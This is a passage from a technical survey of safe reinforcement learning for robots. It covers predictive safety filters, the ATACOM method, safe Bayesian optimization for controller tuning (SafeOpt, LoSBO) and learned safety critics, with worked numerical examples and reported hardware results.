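Predictive safety filters use planning instead of a formula. They borrow from model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller uses a model to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) applies this idea to any learning algorithm. When the policy proposes a command, the filter searches for a sequence of commands that starts as close as possible to the proposed one, stays within all limits and ends in a known safe state, such as a standstill. The robot carries out the first command, and the filter keeps the rest as a backup plan. If the filter finds no new plan at the next step, it follows the old one.

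Suppose the cart is 30 cm from the wall at 1 m/s and the policy proposes full acceleration. One step later the cart would be about 25 cm away at 1.1 m/s and would need 30 cm to stop, so the filter rejects the command because no backup plan exists. Coasting would leave the cart 25 cm away at 1 m/s, which is exactly enough distance to stop, so the filter substitutes coasting and applies full braking from the next step on. The barrier function above, with $\alpha$ = 2, would already have required braking at 1.8 m/s². A predictive filter restricts the policy less but can leave no room for error.

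The filter has to plan far enough ahead for the robot to stop, and longer plans take longer to compute. If the plan covers only five steps, or a quarter of a second, braking can slow the robot by only 0.5 m/s in that time. The filter would then reject any speed above that, even in an empty hall, because it could not find a plan that ends at a standstill.

Schäfer and colleagues argue that checking safety purely online is often too slow for fast control loops, so they do the heavy computation offline. They use a mathematical model to compute which combinations of state and command allow the system to keep satisfying its constraints. During training, the filter moves any command outside this set onto it. They tested the method on a nonlinear laboratory rig with a single axis of motion and report that the policy explored successfully and converged stably on the hardware.

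Training a policy on real equipment with this kind of protection is rare, but one axis is a very small problem. It has three variables (position, speed and the command), so a grid with 100 values for each would have a million cells. An arm with seven joints has 14 state variables and 7 commands, and the same grid would have $10^{42}$ cells. According to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), computing safe sets by dynamic programming, a standard exact method, doesn't scale beyond six continuous state dimensions. The rig therefore supports the principle but provides little evidence about larger robots.

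*Safety Assessment in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the planning idea to limits that nobody has written down. It assumes that failures are permanent, as when a vehicle runs out of fuel. If MPC finds a path from a new state to a known safe state and back, the new state must also be safe.

### Building the constraint into the policy's actions

ATACOM, short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold", changes what the policy's output means instead of correcting it afterwards. For a constraint $k(s) \le 0$, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues introduce a slack variable $\mu$, which measures how much room remains, so that $k(s) + \mu = 0$. They treat $\mu$ as if the controller could also steer it, with

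$$\dot{\mu} = \alpha(\mu)\, u_\mu$$

where $u_\mu$ is an imaginary extra command and $\alpha$ is zero when no room remains. Any movement that uses up room must come with an equal fall in $\mu$, and $\mu$ can fall only ever more slowly as it nears zero. The pairs of real and imaginary commands that respect this balance form the tangent space, and the policy chooses only among them:

$$\begin{bmatrix} u_s \\ u_\mu \end{bmatrix} = -J^{\dagger}\psi - \lambda J^{\dagger} c + B\,u$$

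Here $u_s$ is the command sent to the robot, and $u$ is the policy's output. The columns of the matrix $B$ are the directions that leave $c = k(s) + \mu$ unchanged. The first term cancels the drift $\psi$, which is the change in the constraint that would happen without any command, for example because an obstacle is approaching. The middle term pulls the robot back if it has left the safe set. The matrix $J$ describes how commands affect $c$, and $J^{\dagger}$ is its pseudoinverse, a kind of inverse that also works for non-square matrices.

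For the cart whose command sets its speed, the drift and the correction are zero, so the method only scales the policy's output by $\alpha/\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$. With $\alpha = 3\mu$ and distances in metres, the cart moves at 95% of the chosen speed when the wall is 1 m away, 29% at 10 cm, and 3% at 1 cm. Random exploration can't push it into the wall as long as the computer updates the command often enough.

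ATACOM doesn't need a backup controller, a safe starting policy or optimisation at each step. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues prove that the state stays in the safe set if the model is exact and a suitable command always exists. If the model's error is bounded, the violations are bounded too. The proof also assumes that the robot is never at more limits at once than it has independent commands.

On a simulated Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, ATACOM was safer than control barrier functions and coped better with random disturbances. The paper attributes this to ATACOM reshaping commands gradually near a boundary, whereas the quadratic program used with control barrier functions changes nothing until a violation occurs. ATACOM's faster computation saved only 7 minutes in a 5-hour training run.

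### Air hockey on a real arm

In the most substantial hardware test, a seven-joint KUKA arm had to hit an air hockey puck into the opponent's goal. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues wrote 21 constraints covering the joint ranges, the edges and surface of the table, and the heights of the wrist and elbow. The policy chose joint speeds 50 times a second.

The policy scored in 87% of attempts in simulation but only 12% on the real robot, because small differences in how the arm and puck moved sent the shots off target. Learning from scratch on the arm would have taken more than 100 hours, so the researchers continued training the simulated policy on the hardware. They first recorded 100 episodes with the policy unchanged and used them to correct the value function, whose errors would otherwise have ruined the policy. They then trained for 3,000 episodes over about 24 hours, while a second robot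 with a vacuum gripper put the puck back after each shot.

After 500 episodes the policy was worse than at the start, but after 3,000 it scored in 71% of attempts. A conventional planning method scored in 30%, though its shots were faster (1.23 m/s against the policy's 0.97 m/s). Test episodes were run after every 500 training episodes, and the largest constraint violation in them stayed close to zero. The training episodes between tests are less well documented.

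Air hockey suits the method because the table doesn't move and a low-level controller reliably turns chosen joint speeds into motion. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) had earlier tested it in messier surroundings, using constraints from learned functions that estimate the distance to the nearest surface. These constraints let a TIAGo mobile robot avoid a person while holding a cup upright. According to Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, however, policies in earlier ATACOM work ran on real robots only after training.

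### Do filters slow learning?

A filter can hide information from the learning algorithm. When the cart is 25 cm from the wall at 1 m/s, the filter turns every proposed command into full braking, so the algorithm gets the same result for a slightly bad proposal as for a terrible one. ATACOM avoids this problem, but its scaling slows motion away from the wall as well as toward it, so a cart 1 cm from the wall backs away at only 3% of the chosen speed.

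Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) fix this in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* by checking the direction of each command. After cancelling the drift, their algorithm computes whether the command would bring the robot closer to each limit. It ignores the limits the robot is moving away from and applies the usual scaling for the others. With a perfect model, this preserves ATACOM's guarantee.

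They ran each experiment 15 times in simulation, on air hockey with the KUKA arm, a simpler version with a planar three-joint arm, and a quadrotor avoiding a pillar. The change made ATACOM learn faster and usually perform better in the end. Violations fell or stayed about the same, except in the first stage of training, when the robot moved more freely. Faster play in the KUKA task could cause small violations because the model left out the motor torques and the low-level controller. They have not yet tested the change on hardware, where they hope it will let the arm learn air hockey from scratch.

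Other evidence suggests that a filter need not slow learning. In the simulated quadrotor experiment of *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (2022), the filter took 0.004 seconds on average to correct a command. The filtered policy and an unfiltered one both converged after 400,000 steps, while a policy penalized for violations needed 2 million. The filtered policy was the only one that never broke a constraint. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* argues that learning behind a filter can still lead to the best safe policy. This can hold only if the filter permits every action that policy would take, and a filter with generous margins blocks some of them.

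Several methods aim to keep the filter from interfering with learning. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) uses a predictive filter during training, so that the policy learns on the same filtered system it will later control. The filter also returns the robot to a safe state between episodes. Its tests used a simulated quadrotor and a real Crazyflie. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compares treating the filter as part of the robot's environment with treating it as part of the policy. In the second case, the learning algorithm can calculate how a change in the proposal would change the corrected command, although for the cart at 25 cm the corrected command would not change at all.

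*Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) intervenes before the robot needs an emergency stop. It replaces any command that might trigger one with either a random command that it has verified as safe or the verified command nearest to the original. For multicopter drones, *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) needs no corrections because its policy only switches between a finite number of controllers, each of which engineers have certified in advance to keep the drone inside a safe set. The drone therefore can't discover any behaviour that requires a different controller.

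### When the model or the state estimate is wrong

A filter's protection depends on its model. If the filter assumes the cart can brake at 2 m/s² but the brakes deliver only 1.5, starting full braking at 25 cm means the cart hits the wall at half a metre per second. If the filter had assumed 1.5 m/s² and the brakes delivered 2, the cart would stop 8 cm short. Underestimating the robot's abilities is therefore a simple safeguard, although it reduces performance.

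Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated air hockey when they gave the filter wrong values for the arm's top joint speed. Values between 50% and 90% of the true speed generally produced fewer violations than values between 110% and 150%, but with the lower values the arm hit the puck more slowly and scored less. With an overestimate, the filter calculated commands that the arm could not follow, and the low-level controller reduced them to commands the filter had not checked. Even with the correct value, 0.1% of episodes contained a violation, mainly because the policy updated only 50 times a second and the arm didn't track its commands perfectly.

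Moving obstacles add the problem of estimating their speed. In another simulation, a disc-shaped robot steered by a simple hand-written rule had to reach a target among ten circling obstacles, with ATACOM correcting its commands. The researchers gave the filter either the obstacles' exact velocities, estimates from successive noisy positions, or no velocities at all, so that it treated the obstacles as standing still. Over 1,000 episodes for each setting, the robot reached the target without a collision this often:

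| Top speed of obstacles relative to robot | Exact velocity | Estimated velocity | Treated as still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 93% | 55% |
| 100% | 90% | 64% | 34% |
| 150% | 87% | 58% | 24% |

A better estimator would close much of the gap between the first two columns, but it would not prevent the failures in the first column, where the filter already had exact velocities. The robot could not always get out of the way of obstacles that were faster than it. At equal speeds, it sometimes ended up between several obstacles with no command that avoided them all. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues suggest designing the constraints with reachability analysis, which works out in advance where a system can end up, so that the robot would avoid getting into these situations.

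## Can a robot tune its controller without testing a dangerous setting?

A safety filter checks commands against a model of how the robot moves. Engineers often have no such model, but they have a controller that works badly, such as a PD controller whose gains make a drone fly sluggishly. They then tune it by hand, changing a gain, flying the drone and adjusting the gain again based on the result. Safe Bayesian optimization automates this routine. After each test, it estimates which nearby settings are also safe and tries one of them next. It has improved a real quadrotor's controller in 30 test flights. But it works best with a handful of parameters, and its formal guarantee depends on quantities that engineers rarely know.

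The robot changes its settings only between tests, and each test is a complete run, such as a five-second manoeuvre. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, write the setting as $a$, which might be a pair of gains. Each run gives noisy measurements of the performance $f(a)$ and of one or more safety quantities $g_i(a)$, defined so that the run is safe if none is negative. A safety quantity could be the smallest distance to an obstacle during the run, minus the required clearance. Nobody knows these functions in advance. The robot starts with at least one setting known to be safe, even if it performs poorly. Engineers can often find such a setting in simulation or from experience.

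### Predicting a test before running it

A Gaussian process turns the results of past tests into a prediction for every untested setting and a measure of how uncertain that prediction is. It treats the unknown values of $g$ at different settings as random numbers with a joint normal distribution. A function called the kernel, $k(a,a')$, sets the covariance between the values at two settings. Settings that are close together have strongly correlated values, so a test of one reveals a lot about the other. After $n$ tests with results $y$, the prediction and its variance are

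$$\mu_n(a) = k_n(a)\,(K_n + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\, y, \qquad \sigma_n^2(a) = k(a,a) - k_n(a)\,(K_n + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_n(a)^{\top}$$

where $k_n(a)$ lists the covariances between $a$ and the tested settings, $K_n$ holds the covariances among the tested settings, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise and $I$ is the identity matrix. The results $y$ don't appear in the second formula, so the uncertainty depends only on which settings the robot has tested.

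Suppose one test of the starting setting gives a safety margin of 1.5, where 0 is the threshold. The Gaussian process's prior for the margin has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The table below uses the same type of kernel as Berkenkamp and colleagues' quadrotor experiments. Its distances are in units of the kernel's length scale, which is roughly how far a setting has to move before the margin can change a lot.

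| Distance from tested setting | Predicted margin | Standard deviation | Lower bound (prediction minus two standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.49 | 0.10 | 1.29 |
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1.17 | 0.62 | −0.08 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.88 | −1.04 |

All four predictions are above the threshold, but only the first two lower bounds are. The robot may therefore test a setting 0.3 length scales away, but not one 0.5 away. Doubling the length scale would have let the robot move twice as far after the same test, so the choice of length scale affects safety.

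Ordinary Bayesian optimization uses the same predictions without this restriction. One common version tests the setting with the highest upper bound. Uncertainty raises the upper bound, so the robot may test settings that little is known about.

### How SafeOpt chooses the next setting

Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, the best-known safe method, in 2015. In their version, a setting was safe if its performance stayed above a minimum. Berkenkamp and colleagues extended the method to several safety quantities separate from performance. Each round of the method has four steps.

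1. **Bounds.** For every setting on a finite list, the algorithm computes a lower bound $l_n(a) = \mu_{n-1}(a) - \beta\,\sigma_{n-1}(a)$ and an upper bound $u_n(a) = \mu_{n-1}(a) + \beta\,\sigma_{n-1}(a)$, for performance and for each safety quantity. The factor $\beta$ sets how cautious the bounds are. The algorithm keeps only the part of each new interval that overlaps the old one, so the bounds never loosen.

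2. **Growth of the safe set.** The algorithm assumes a smoothness limit $L$, called a Lipschitz constant, like the earlier bound of 2 degrees of tilt per unit of stiffness. It then adds every setting $a'$ that is close enough to some setting $a$ already in the safe set:

$$l_n(a) - L\,\lVert a - a' \rVert \ge 0$$

With several safety quantities, $a'$ has to pass this check for each of them.

3. **Candidates.** Two kinds of safe settings are worth testing. A setting may be the best if its upper bound on performance is at least as high as the highest lower bound of any safe setting. A setting may enlarge the safe set if a test result equal to its upper bound on safety would certify at least one new setting.

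4. **Choice.** Among these candidates, the robot tests the one with the widest interval for performance or for any safety quantity.

Suppose the lower bound on safety at some setting is 0.6 above the threshold and $L$ is 2. Safety can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so all settings within 0.3 are certified. If the upper bound is 1.0 above the threshold, a favorable test result could extend this distance to 0.5. The setting counts as one that may enlarge the safe set if any settings in that extra range are still uncertified. In the middle of a large safe set, even a favorable result would certify nothing new, so the robot tests there only if the setting might be the best one.

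Early on, the most uncertain candidates usually lie near the edge of the safe set, so SafeOpt mostly explores outwards. When test results come close to the threshold, it starts to alternate between expanding the safe set and refining the best settings it has found. When engineers stop the process, they choose the safe setting with the highest lower bound on performance.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that if the bounds are valid and $L$ is correct, with a probability the engineers choose, such as 99%, no test in the entire run breaks a safety constraint. After a finite number of tests, the chosen setting is also close to the best one SafeOpt could reach safely from its starting point.

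The robot may be unable to reach the best safe setting. If soft and stiff gains are both safe but medium gains make the robot oscillate, a robot that starts with soft gains never reaches the stiff ones, because it can only move to settings close to ones already certified as safe. GoSafe (2021), by Baumann and colleagues, avoids this with a backup controller that can take over during a test. The robot can then try an uncertified setting, because that setting alone no longer has to keep the whole run safe. The backup must still be able to rescue the robot from whatever state the test leads to, which is the same problem safety filters face near the point of no return.

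### When the assumed limit is wrong

In the example above, the algorithm certified a setting 0.3 away because it assumed $L = 2$. If the true constant is 4, the safety quantity could fall by 1.2 over that distance, from 0.6 above the threshold to 0.6 below it. The robot could then test an unsafe setting that the algorithm had certified, even though the lower bound at the first setting was correct.

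This mistake is easy to make because behaviour often changes slowly across well-behaved settings and quickly near instability. A drone's tracking error may hardly change as a gain rises, until the drone starts to oscillate. Engineers who estimate $L$ from the well-behaved settings will underestimate it near instability, where accuracy matters most.

Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore left $L$ out of their practical version. They point out that a wrong constant makes the algorithm either too cautious or unsafe, and that the kernel already contains smoothness assumptions that are easier to specify. Their robot may test any setting whose lower bound is above the threshold, as in the table. They show that the safety guarantee still holds if $\beta$ is large enough, but they can no longer prove that the algorithm explores every setting it can safely reach.

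For the experiments they set $\beta$ to 2, because the theoretical value can be too cautious to be practical. They note that a constant value roughly limits the chance of failure per test, not over the whole run. For example, suppose every test lies exactly on the edge of the permitted region and the errors are independent and normally distributed. Each test then has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe, and a run of 30 tests has about a 50% chance of including at least one unsafe setting. Most tests lie well inside the region, so the real risk should be lower.

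They also fixed the length scales and the other kernel parameters before the first flight. Many users of Bayesian optimization fit these parameters to the data as it arrives, but the algorithm chooses which data to collect, so the fit may produce bounds that don't contain the true function.

### Tuning a quadrotor

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small commercial quadrotor whose onboard software is proprietary. An overhead camera system measured its position. The algorithm needed less than a second of computing per test, so the drone could run one test after another without help. Each experiment tuned two parameters.

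| Task | Parameters | Safety constraint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 1 m sideways | Two PD gains | Not much worse than the starting controller | 30 tests, none below the threshold |
| Move 1 m sideways | Time constant and damping of a nonlinear controller | Tracking error only | Serious crash, experiment stopped |
| Move 1 m sideways | Same | Tracking error, and rotation below 0.5 radians per second | Stopped expanding before any violation |
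| Fly a 1 m circle at 1 m/s | Same | Tracking error below 0.2 m, same rotation limit | Only safe settings tested |
| Fly the circle faster | Same | Same | Speed raised to 1.8 m/s |

In the first experiment, the permitted range deliberately included gains that would certainly have crashed the drone. The starting gains were poor, and lowering them further made the controller unstable. The algorithm first tested a few settings close to the starting gains, then more widely spaced ones to enlarge the safe set, and finally many settings near the best one. The tuned controller moved the drone smoothly and quickly to its target.

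The crash in the second experiment came from the choice of constraint. The researchers had defined safety as accurate tracking, and the algorithm found that a shorter time constant, which makes the drone react more aggressively, improved tracking. But aggressive control also amplifies measurement noise, which can make the drone crash. SafeOpt only keeps the quantity that engineers measure within safe limits, so it could choose a setting that tracked well and still crashed the drone.

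After the researchers added the limit on rotation, the algorithm avoided the short time constants and tried stronger damping instead, which allowed slightly faster tracking within the limits. The constraint left little room for improvement because the drone could barely do the manoeuvre while rotating at less than 0.4 radians per second.

In the last experiment, the researchers added flying speed to the Gaussian process as a context, a condition that affects the result but that the algorithm doesn't tune. The kernel then treats two tests as similar only if both their settings and their speeds are similar, which let the drone reuse data from slow circles at higher speeds. The researchers raised the speed to 1.8 m/s by always choosing the highest speed for which the Gaussian process already certified a setting as safe. At 1.8 m/s the motors reached their limits, the drone lagged behind its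 target, and the best controller was gentler than at 1 m/s. Any faster circle would have broken the limit on tracking error.

These results show that the method can work on hardware, but they are weak evidence about how often it fails. If each test had an independent 5% risk of a violation, a run of 30 tests would still finish without one about one time in five. The length scales chosen for the nonlinear controller also turned out to be conservative, and the same choices would have been less safe on a robot whose behaviour changed faster.

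### The norm that nobody knows

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) examined whether the guarantee applies to the versions people run. They report that every implementation they knew of replaced the theoretical value of $\beta$ with a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. The proof does not guarantee safety when $\beta$ is an arbitrary constant. GoSafe used 3, and Sebastian Trimpe helped write both GoSafe and this critique.

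The theoretical value is hard to use because it contains a number called the function norm. In one of the tightest known versions, the factor is

$$\beta_t = \lVert g \rVert_k + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{2\ln\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\det\left(I + \frac{1}{\lambda}K_t\right)\right)}$$

where $R$ bounds the measurement noise in a statistical sense, $\lambda$ is the noise variance that the Gaussian process assumes, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bounds fail at any point. Engineers can choose or estimate all of these. The first term, $\lVert g \rVert_k$, is the norm of the unknown function itself.

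The norm measures how large and how wavy a function is, relative to the kernel. The functions that the theory covers are, roughly, weighted sums of bumps shaped like the kernel:

$$g = \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(\cdot, x_i), \qquad \lVert g \rVert_k^2 = \sum_i \sum_j \alpha_i \alpha_j\, k(x_i, x_j)$$

If the kernel has a height of 1, a function with one bump of height 1 has a norm of 1, and a function with a hundred such bumps, far enough apart not to overlap, has a norm of 10. Both functions stay between 0 and 1, and they look identical near any one bump. To know the norm, the engineers would have to know how many bumps there are in regions the robot has never tested.

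Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into an upper limit on it. One description interprets the norm as a kind of energy that penalizes rapid oscillations, which helps intuition but doesn't give a numerical limit. They add that the function may not belong to the family that the kernel describes, for example because the engineers chose the wrong length scale.

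To test whether this matters in practice, they first drew 100 artificial functions with a norm of exactly 10. For each function, they generated 10,000 noisy data sets and checked whether the band with $\beta = 2$ contained the true function everywhere. On average, it failed for about 27% of the data sets. The spread in failure rates between functions was larger than that average, so $\beta = 2$ was much safer for some functions than for others.

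They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function, from random safe starting points, and counted the runs that tested at least one unsafe setting. They gave the algorithm a Lipschitz constant 10% above the true one, so any failures came from the bounds.

| Bounds | Runs with an unsafe test, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Constant $\beta = 2$ | 2,862 |
| Formula with the true norm | 0 |
| Formula with a norm of 2.5 | 1,338 |

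The formula was correct and its target failure rate was 1%, but with a norm of 2.5 the actual rate was more than 13%. These rates come from one artificial function with a demanding threshold, so they don't predict how often a real robot would fail. But the function and the noise otherwise matched the theory's assumptions exactly, and a real robot probably won't match them as well.

Guessing a very large norm does not solve the problem, because it limits how far the robot can explore. If $\beta$ in the earlier table were 10, the smallest value the formula allows for a norm of 10, the robot could move only 0.07 length scales from the tested setting after one test, compared with 0.47 for $\beta = 2$. Repeated tests would narrow the bounds and let it move a little further, but Fiedler and colleagues warn that the algorithm can get stuck if the norm is much too large. They add that nobody can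 say what would count as a very cautious guess.

### Relying on the slope alone

Fiedler and colleagues propose a method called LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization), which removes the Gaussian process from the safety decision. If a test of setting $a$ gives the result $y$, the noise never exceeds $E$ and the slope never exceeds $L$, then a new setting $a'$ is safe whenever

$$y - E - L\,\lVert a - a' \rVert \ge 0$$

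The result follows because the true value at $a$ is at least $y - E$, and the value can fall by at most $L$ times the distance between $a$ and $a'$. It is certain if both limits are correct. The Gaussian process is still used to choose which safe setting to test next, so a bad choice of $\beta$ or the kernel can slow the search but can't make it unsafe. Engineers can therefore adjust $\beta$ during a run.

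With a measured margin of 0.7, a noise limit of 0.1 and $L = 2$, LoSBO certifies settings within 0.3, as in the earlier example. If the true constant is 4, the robot can again end up 0.6 below the threshold. LoSBO therefore does not solve the problem of a wrong $L$, but it replaces a number that engineers cannot estimate with one they at least understand, the robot's sensitivity to a change in its settings.

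Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving $L$ from physics or detailed simulations, and leave engineers to judge in each case whether the result is trustworthy. The robot's own tests can't be used to estimate $L$, as the 2024 paper explains, because those tests would have to be safe before anyone knew $L$. A limit taken from a simulator is only as reliable as the simulator is near the point where the real robot becomes unstable.

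Noise can also exceed the limit $E$. On a robot, noise includes everything that differs between two runs with the same setting, such as a gust of wind or a slightly different starting position. A single disturbance larger than $E$ can make a poor setting look good enough for the algorithm to certify its neighbours as safe.

In simulated tests on artificial functions, LoSBO performed well against a version of SafeOpt with the theoretical bounds. There is no proof that LoSBO will find the best reachable setting, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it would fail to explore properly in some unusual cases, though they never saw this in their experiments.

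### Estimating the norm, or accepting crashes

Another reply to the objection is to keep the norm but estimate it from data, as Tokmak and colleagues have proposed. The safety guarantee needs an upper limit on the norm, but Fiedler and colleagues point out that the known ways of calculating it from a finite number of function values give only lower limits. Every further test can reveal another bump and raise the estimate. Getting an upper limit from the data therefore requires assuming that the untested region resembles the tested one. This is a weaker requirement than knowing the norm in advance, but the assumption is least reliable at the start, when the robot has run only a few tests in a small region.

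If the robot survives its mistakes, strict safety may not be worthwhile. Fiedler and colleagues say that a method designed to avoid every violation is a poor choice when a crash is only a failed run, since allowing a few crashes permits bolder exploration and often produces a better final controller. Some methods that tolerate crashes add a second model that learns which settings cause them, so the search can avoid those settings. Others allow a fixed number of failures.

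A crash is a problem for these methods because a run that ends early often gives no usable performance score. Engineers commonly assign the crashed run a fixed penalty. But Gaussian processes handle smooth functions best, and a large penalty creates an abrupt change in score between settings that work and settings that don't. An alternative is to give the run a pessimistic but plausible score based on the Gaussian process's prediction.

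### Results on other machines

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 papers in which Bayesian optimization tuned controllers directly on hardware. Only 16 of them used safe exploration, while 57 used the plain method with no special treatment of safety. The machines in those 16 papers include quadrotors, rotary drives, a legged robot and a racing car. GoSafe's hardware test used a Furuta pendulum, in which the controller must keep a pendulum upright on a rotating arm.

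Angela Schoellig, who helped write the quadrotor study, and Menn and Trimpe, who helped write the critique, all contributed to the review. They agree that most hardware studies set $\beta$ to 2 or 3, which often invalidates the theoretical guarantee but may still make the robot usefully cautious. Many of the studies also fixed the kernel parameters in advance, as Berkenkamp and colleagues did, and short length scales are the most common choice.

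Wischnewski and colleagues reported safety violations when they tuned the controller of a physical autonomous racing car in 2019 with $\beta = 2$. They attributed the violations to badly chosen kernel parameters. They too had fixed these parameters before the experiment, which prevents the algorithm from fitting the kernel to misleading data but can't correct a wrong choice.

The Lipschitz approach has also been used beyond artificial functions. Menn and colleagues (2024) applied it to a car's lateral controller, which keeps the vehicle on its path. Stenger and colleagues cite this work as an example of practical benefit outside the laboratory, since automatic tuning reduces the time and expertise needed to adapt a controller to a new vehicle. They add that finding a valid Lipschitz constant is not trivial, and suggest a sensitivity analysis or a simulation.

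A robot can also change while it is being tuned. If a motor wears out, a setting that passed its test last week may no longer be safe, and every safety certificate based on that test becomes doubtful. Holzapfel and colleagues (2024) combined safe exploration with a rule that triggers new learning when it detects a change, and applied this to a quadcopter whose dynamics changed over time. König and colleagues (2021) instead built the expected drift into the Gaussian process and tested it on a simulated drive with slowly changing friction. The first method needs some data from the changed robot before it can react, while the second needs a correct assumption about how quickly the robot changes.

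### How many parameters it can handle

Most of the reviewed hardware studies tuned fewer than ten parameters. One reason is that SafeOpt checks a finite list of settings. With 20 values per parameter, two parameters give 400 settings, but six give 64 million. Another reason is that engineers have to choose a suitable kernel for a function of many variables, which Berkenkamp and colleagues describe as a statistical problem in its own right.

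Several methods avoid searching the full list of settings. One uses a swarm of moving candidate points, though its safety guarantee is only heuristic. Another limits each round to a randomly chosen low-dimensional slice of the settings, and its developers have used it to tune a particle accelerator. GoSafeOpt, a successor to GoSafe, is designed for robots with more parameters. Fiedler and colleagues also developed LoS-GP-UCB, which applies LoSBO's safety rule and then searches locally for the next setting from many random starting points. They recommend it for a moderate number of parameters.

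None of these methods is meant for a neural network with thousands of weights. For those, researchers use other approaches, such as learning a model of the robot and training the whole policy on it. Safe Bayesian optimization suits a robot that already has a sensible controller with a few adjustable numbers, and a test that is short and repeatable. Its users still have to choose the kernel and $\beta$ before the first test. Stenger and colleagues say an important next step is to show how to make these choices in an application outside the laboratory.

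## Can a robot learn to predict danger before it happens?

Safe Bayesian optimization tunes only a few parameters, and safety filters need a model of how the robot moves. Neither is much use for a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets, because nobody has a formula for how the sweets slide. But anyone can see whether the sweets have spilled, and a safety critic learns from such judgements. The critic is a neural network that estimates how likely a constraint violation is if the robot takes a given action now. Critics have cut failures by half or more in some simulations and have reduced them on real robot arms. However, they need examples of failure, and they are least reliable in situations those examples don't cover.

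### Scoring the risk of an action

Suppose that a violation ends the episode, and let $c_t$ be 1 if the robot is violating a constraint at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, define the critic's score for an action as the expected discounted sum of these signals if the robot takes that action and then follows its policy $\pi$:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,c_t + \gamma_{\text{risk}}\,c_{t+1} + \gamma_{\text{risk}}^2\,c_{t+2} + \dots\right]$$

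Here $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is a discount factor for risk, separate from the one for reward. Without discounting ($\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 1$), the score is the probability of a violation in the rest of the episode.

To measure this average directly, the robot would have to repeat the action from the same state many times. The critic instead learns from single steps. If $c_t = 1$, the episode is over and the score is 1. If $c_t = 0$, the first term disappears, and what remains is $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ times the score at the next step. The two cases together give the learning rule:

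$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right]$$

Each recorded step is one training example. The algorithm computes the right-hand side from what happened in that step, using a slightly older copy of the critic for the next score, and adjusts the critic to bring its prediction closer to that value. After a fall, the critic first learns a high score for the step just before it. Further training passes part of that score back to earlier steps, so the lean that precedes a fall also starts to get a high score.

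The critic's danger score for an action depends on what the policy does afterwards. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that even a cautious action looks dangerous in data from a random early policy, because reckless actions followed it. They therefore train the critic mainly on recent runs in which the critic had already screened the policy's actions.

### How early the alarm comes

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, describe a method in which a second policy takes over when the score exceeds a threshold. On a surgical robot that had to steer around obstacles, they used $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.55$ and a threshold of 0.05. Even a perfect critic then raises the alarm late. A violation that is certain to happen $k$ steps from now scores $0.55^k$, and one that happens with probability $p$ scores $p \times 0.55^k$:

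| Steps until the violation | Score if it is certain | Lowest probability that triggers the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 17% |
| 3 | 0.17 | 30% |
| 4 | 0.092 | 55% |
| 5 | 0.0503 | 99% |
| 6 | 0.028 | none |

With a threshold of 0.05, the critic lets through a collision that is certain to happen in six steps, so the threshold is not a 5% limit on risk. The critic flags a violation that is certain to happen only if it is at most $\ln\varepsilon / \ln\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ steps ahead, where $\varepsilon$ is the threshold. By this formula, the settings that Thananjeyan and colleagues chose for their simulated tasks give two to eight steps of warning.

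Whether five steps are enough depends on the robot. The cart from the safety-filter example receives 20 commands a second and brakes at 2 m/s². If its policy keeps driving at 1 m/s, the alarm comes 25 cm from the wall, which is exactly its stopping distance. At 2 m/s the alarm comes at 50 cm, but the cart needs a metre to stop.

Raising $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ to 0.9 would extend the warning to 28 steps, but the critic would then also flag the slower cart 1.4 m from the wall, when it still has plenty of time to brake. In their navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues found that setting $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ too high spread large scores over so much of the map that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart. Lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01 at the original discount adds only two steps, and an error of 0.01 in the network's output is then enough to trigger or suppress an alarm.

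### Penalising risk and filtering actions

The simplest use of a critic is as a penalty in training. The policy learns to maximise its estimated reward minus

$$\nu\,\left(Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) - \varepsilon\right)$$

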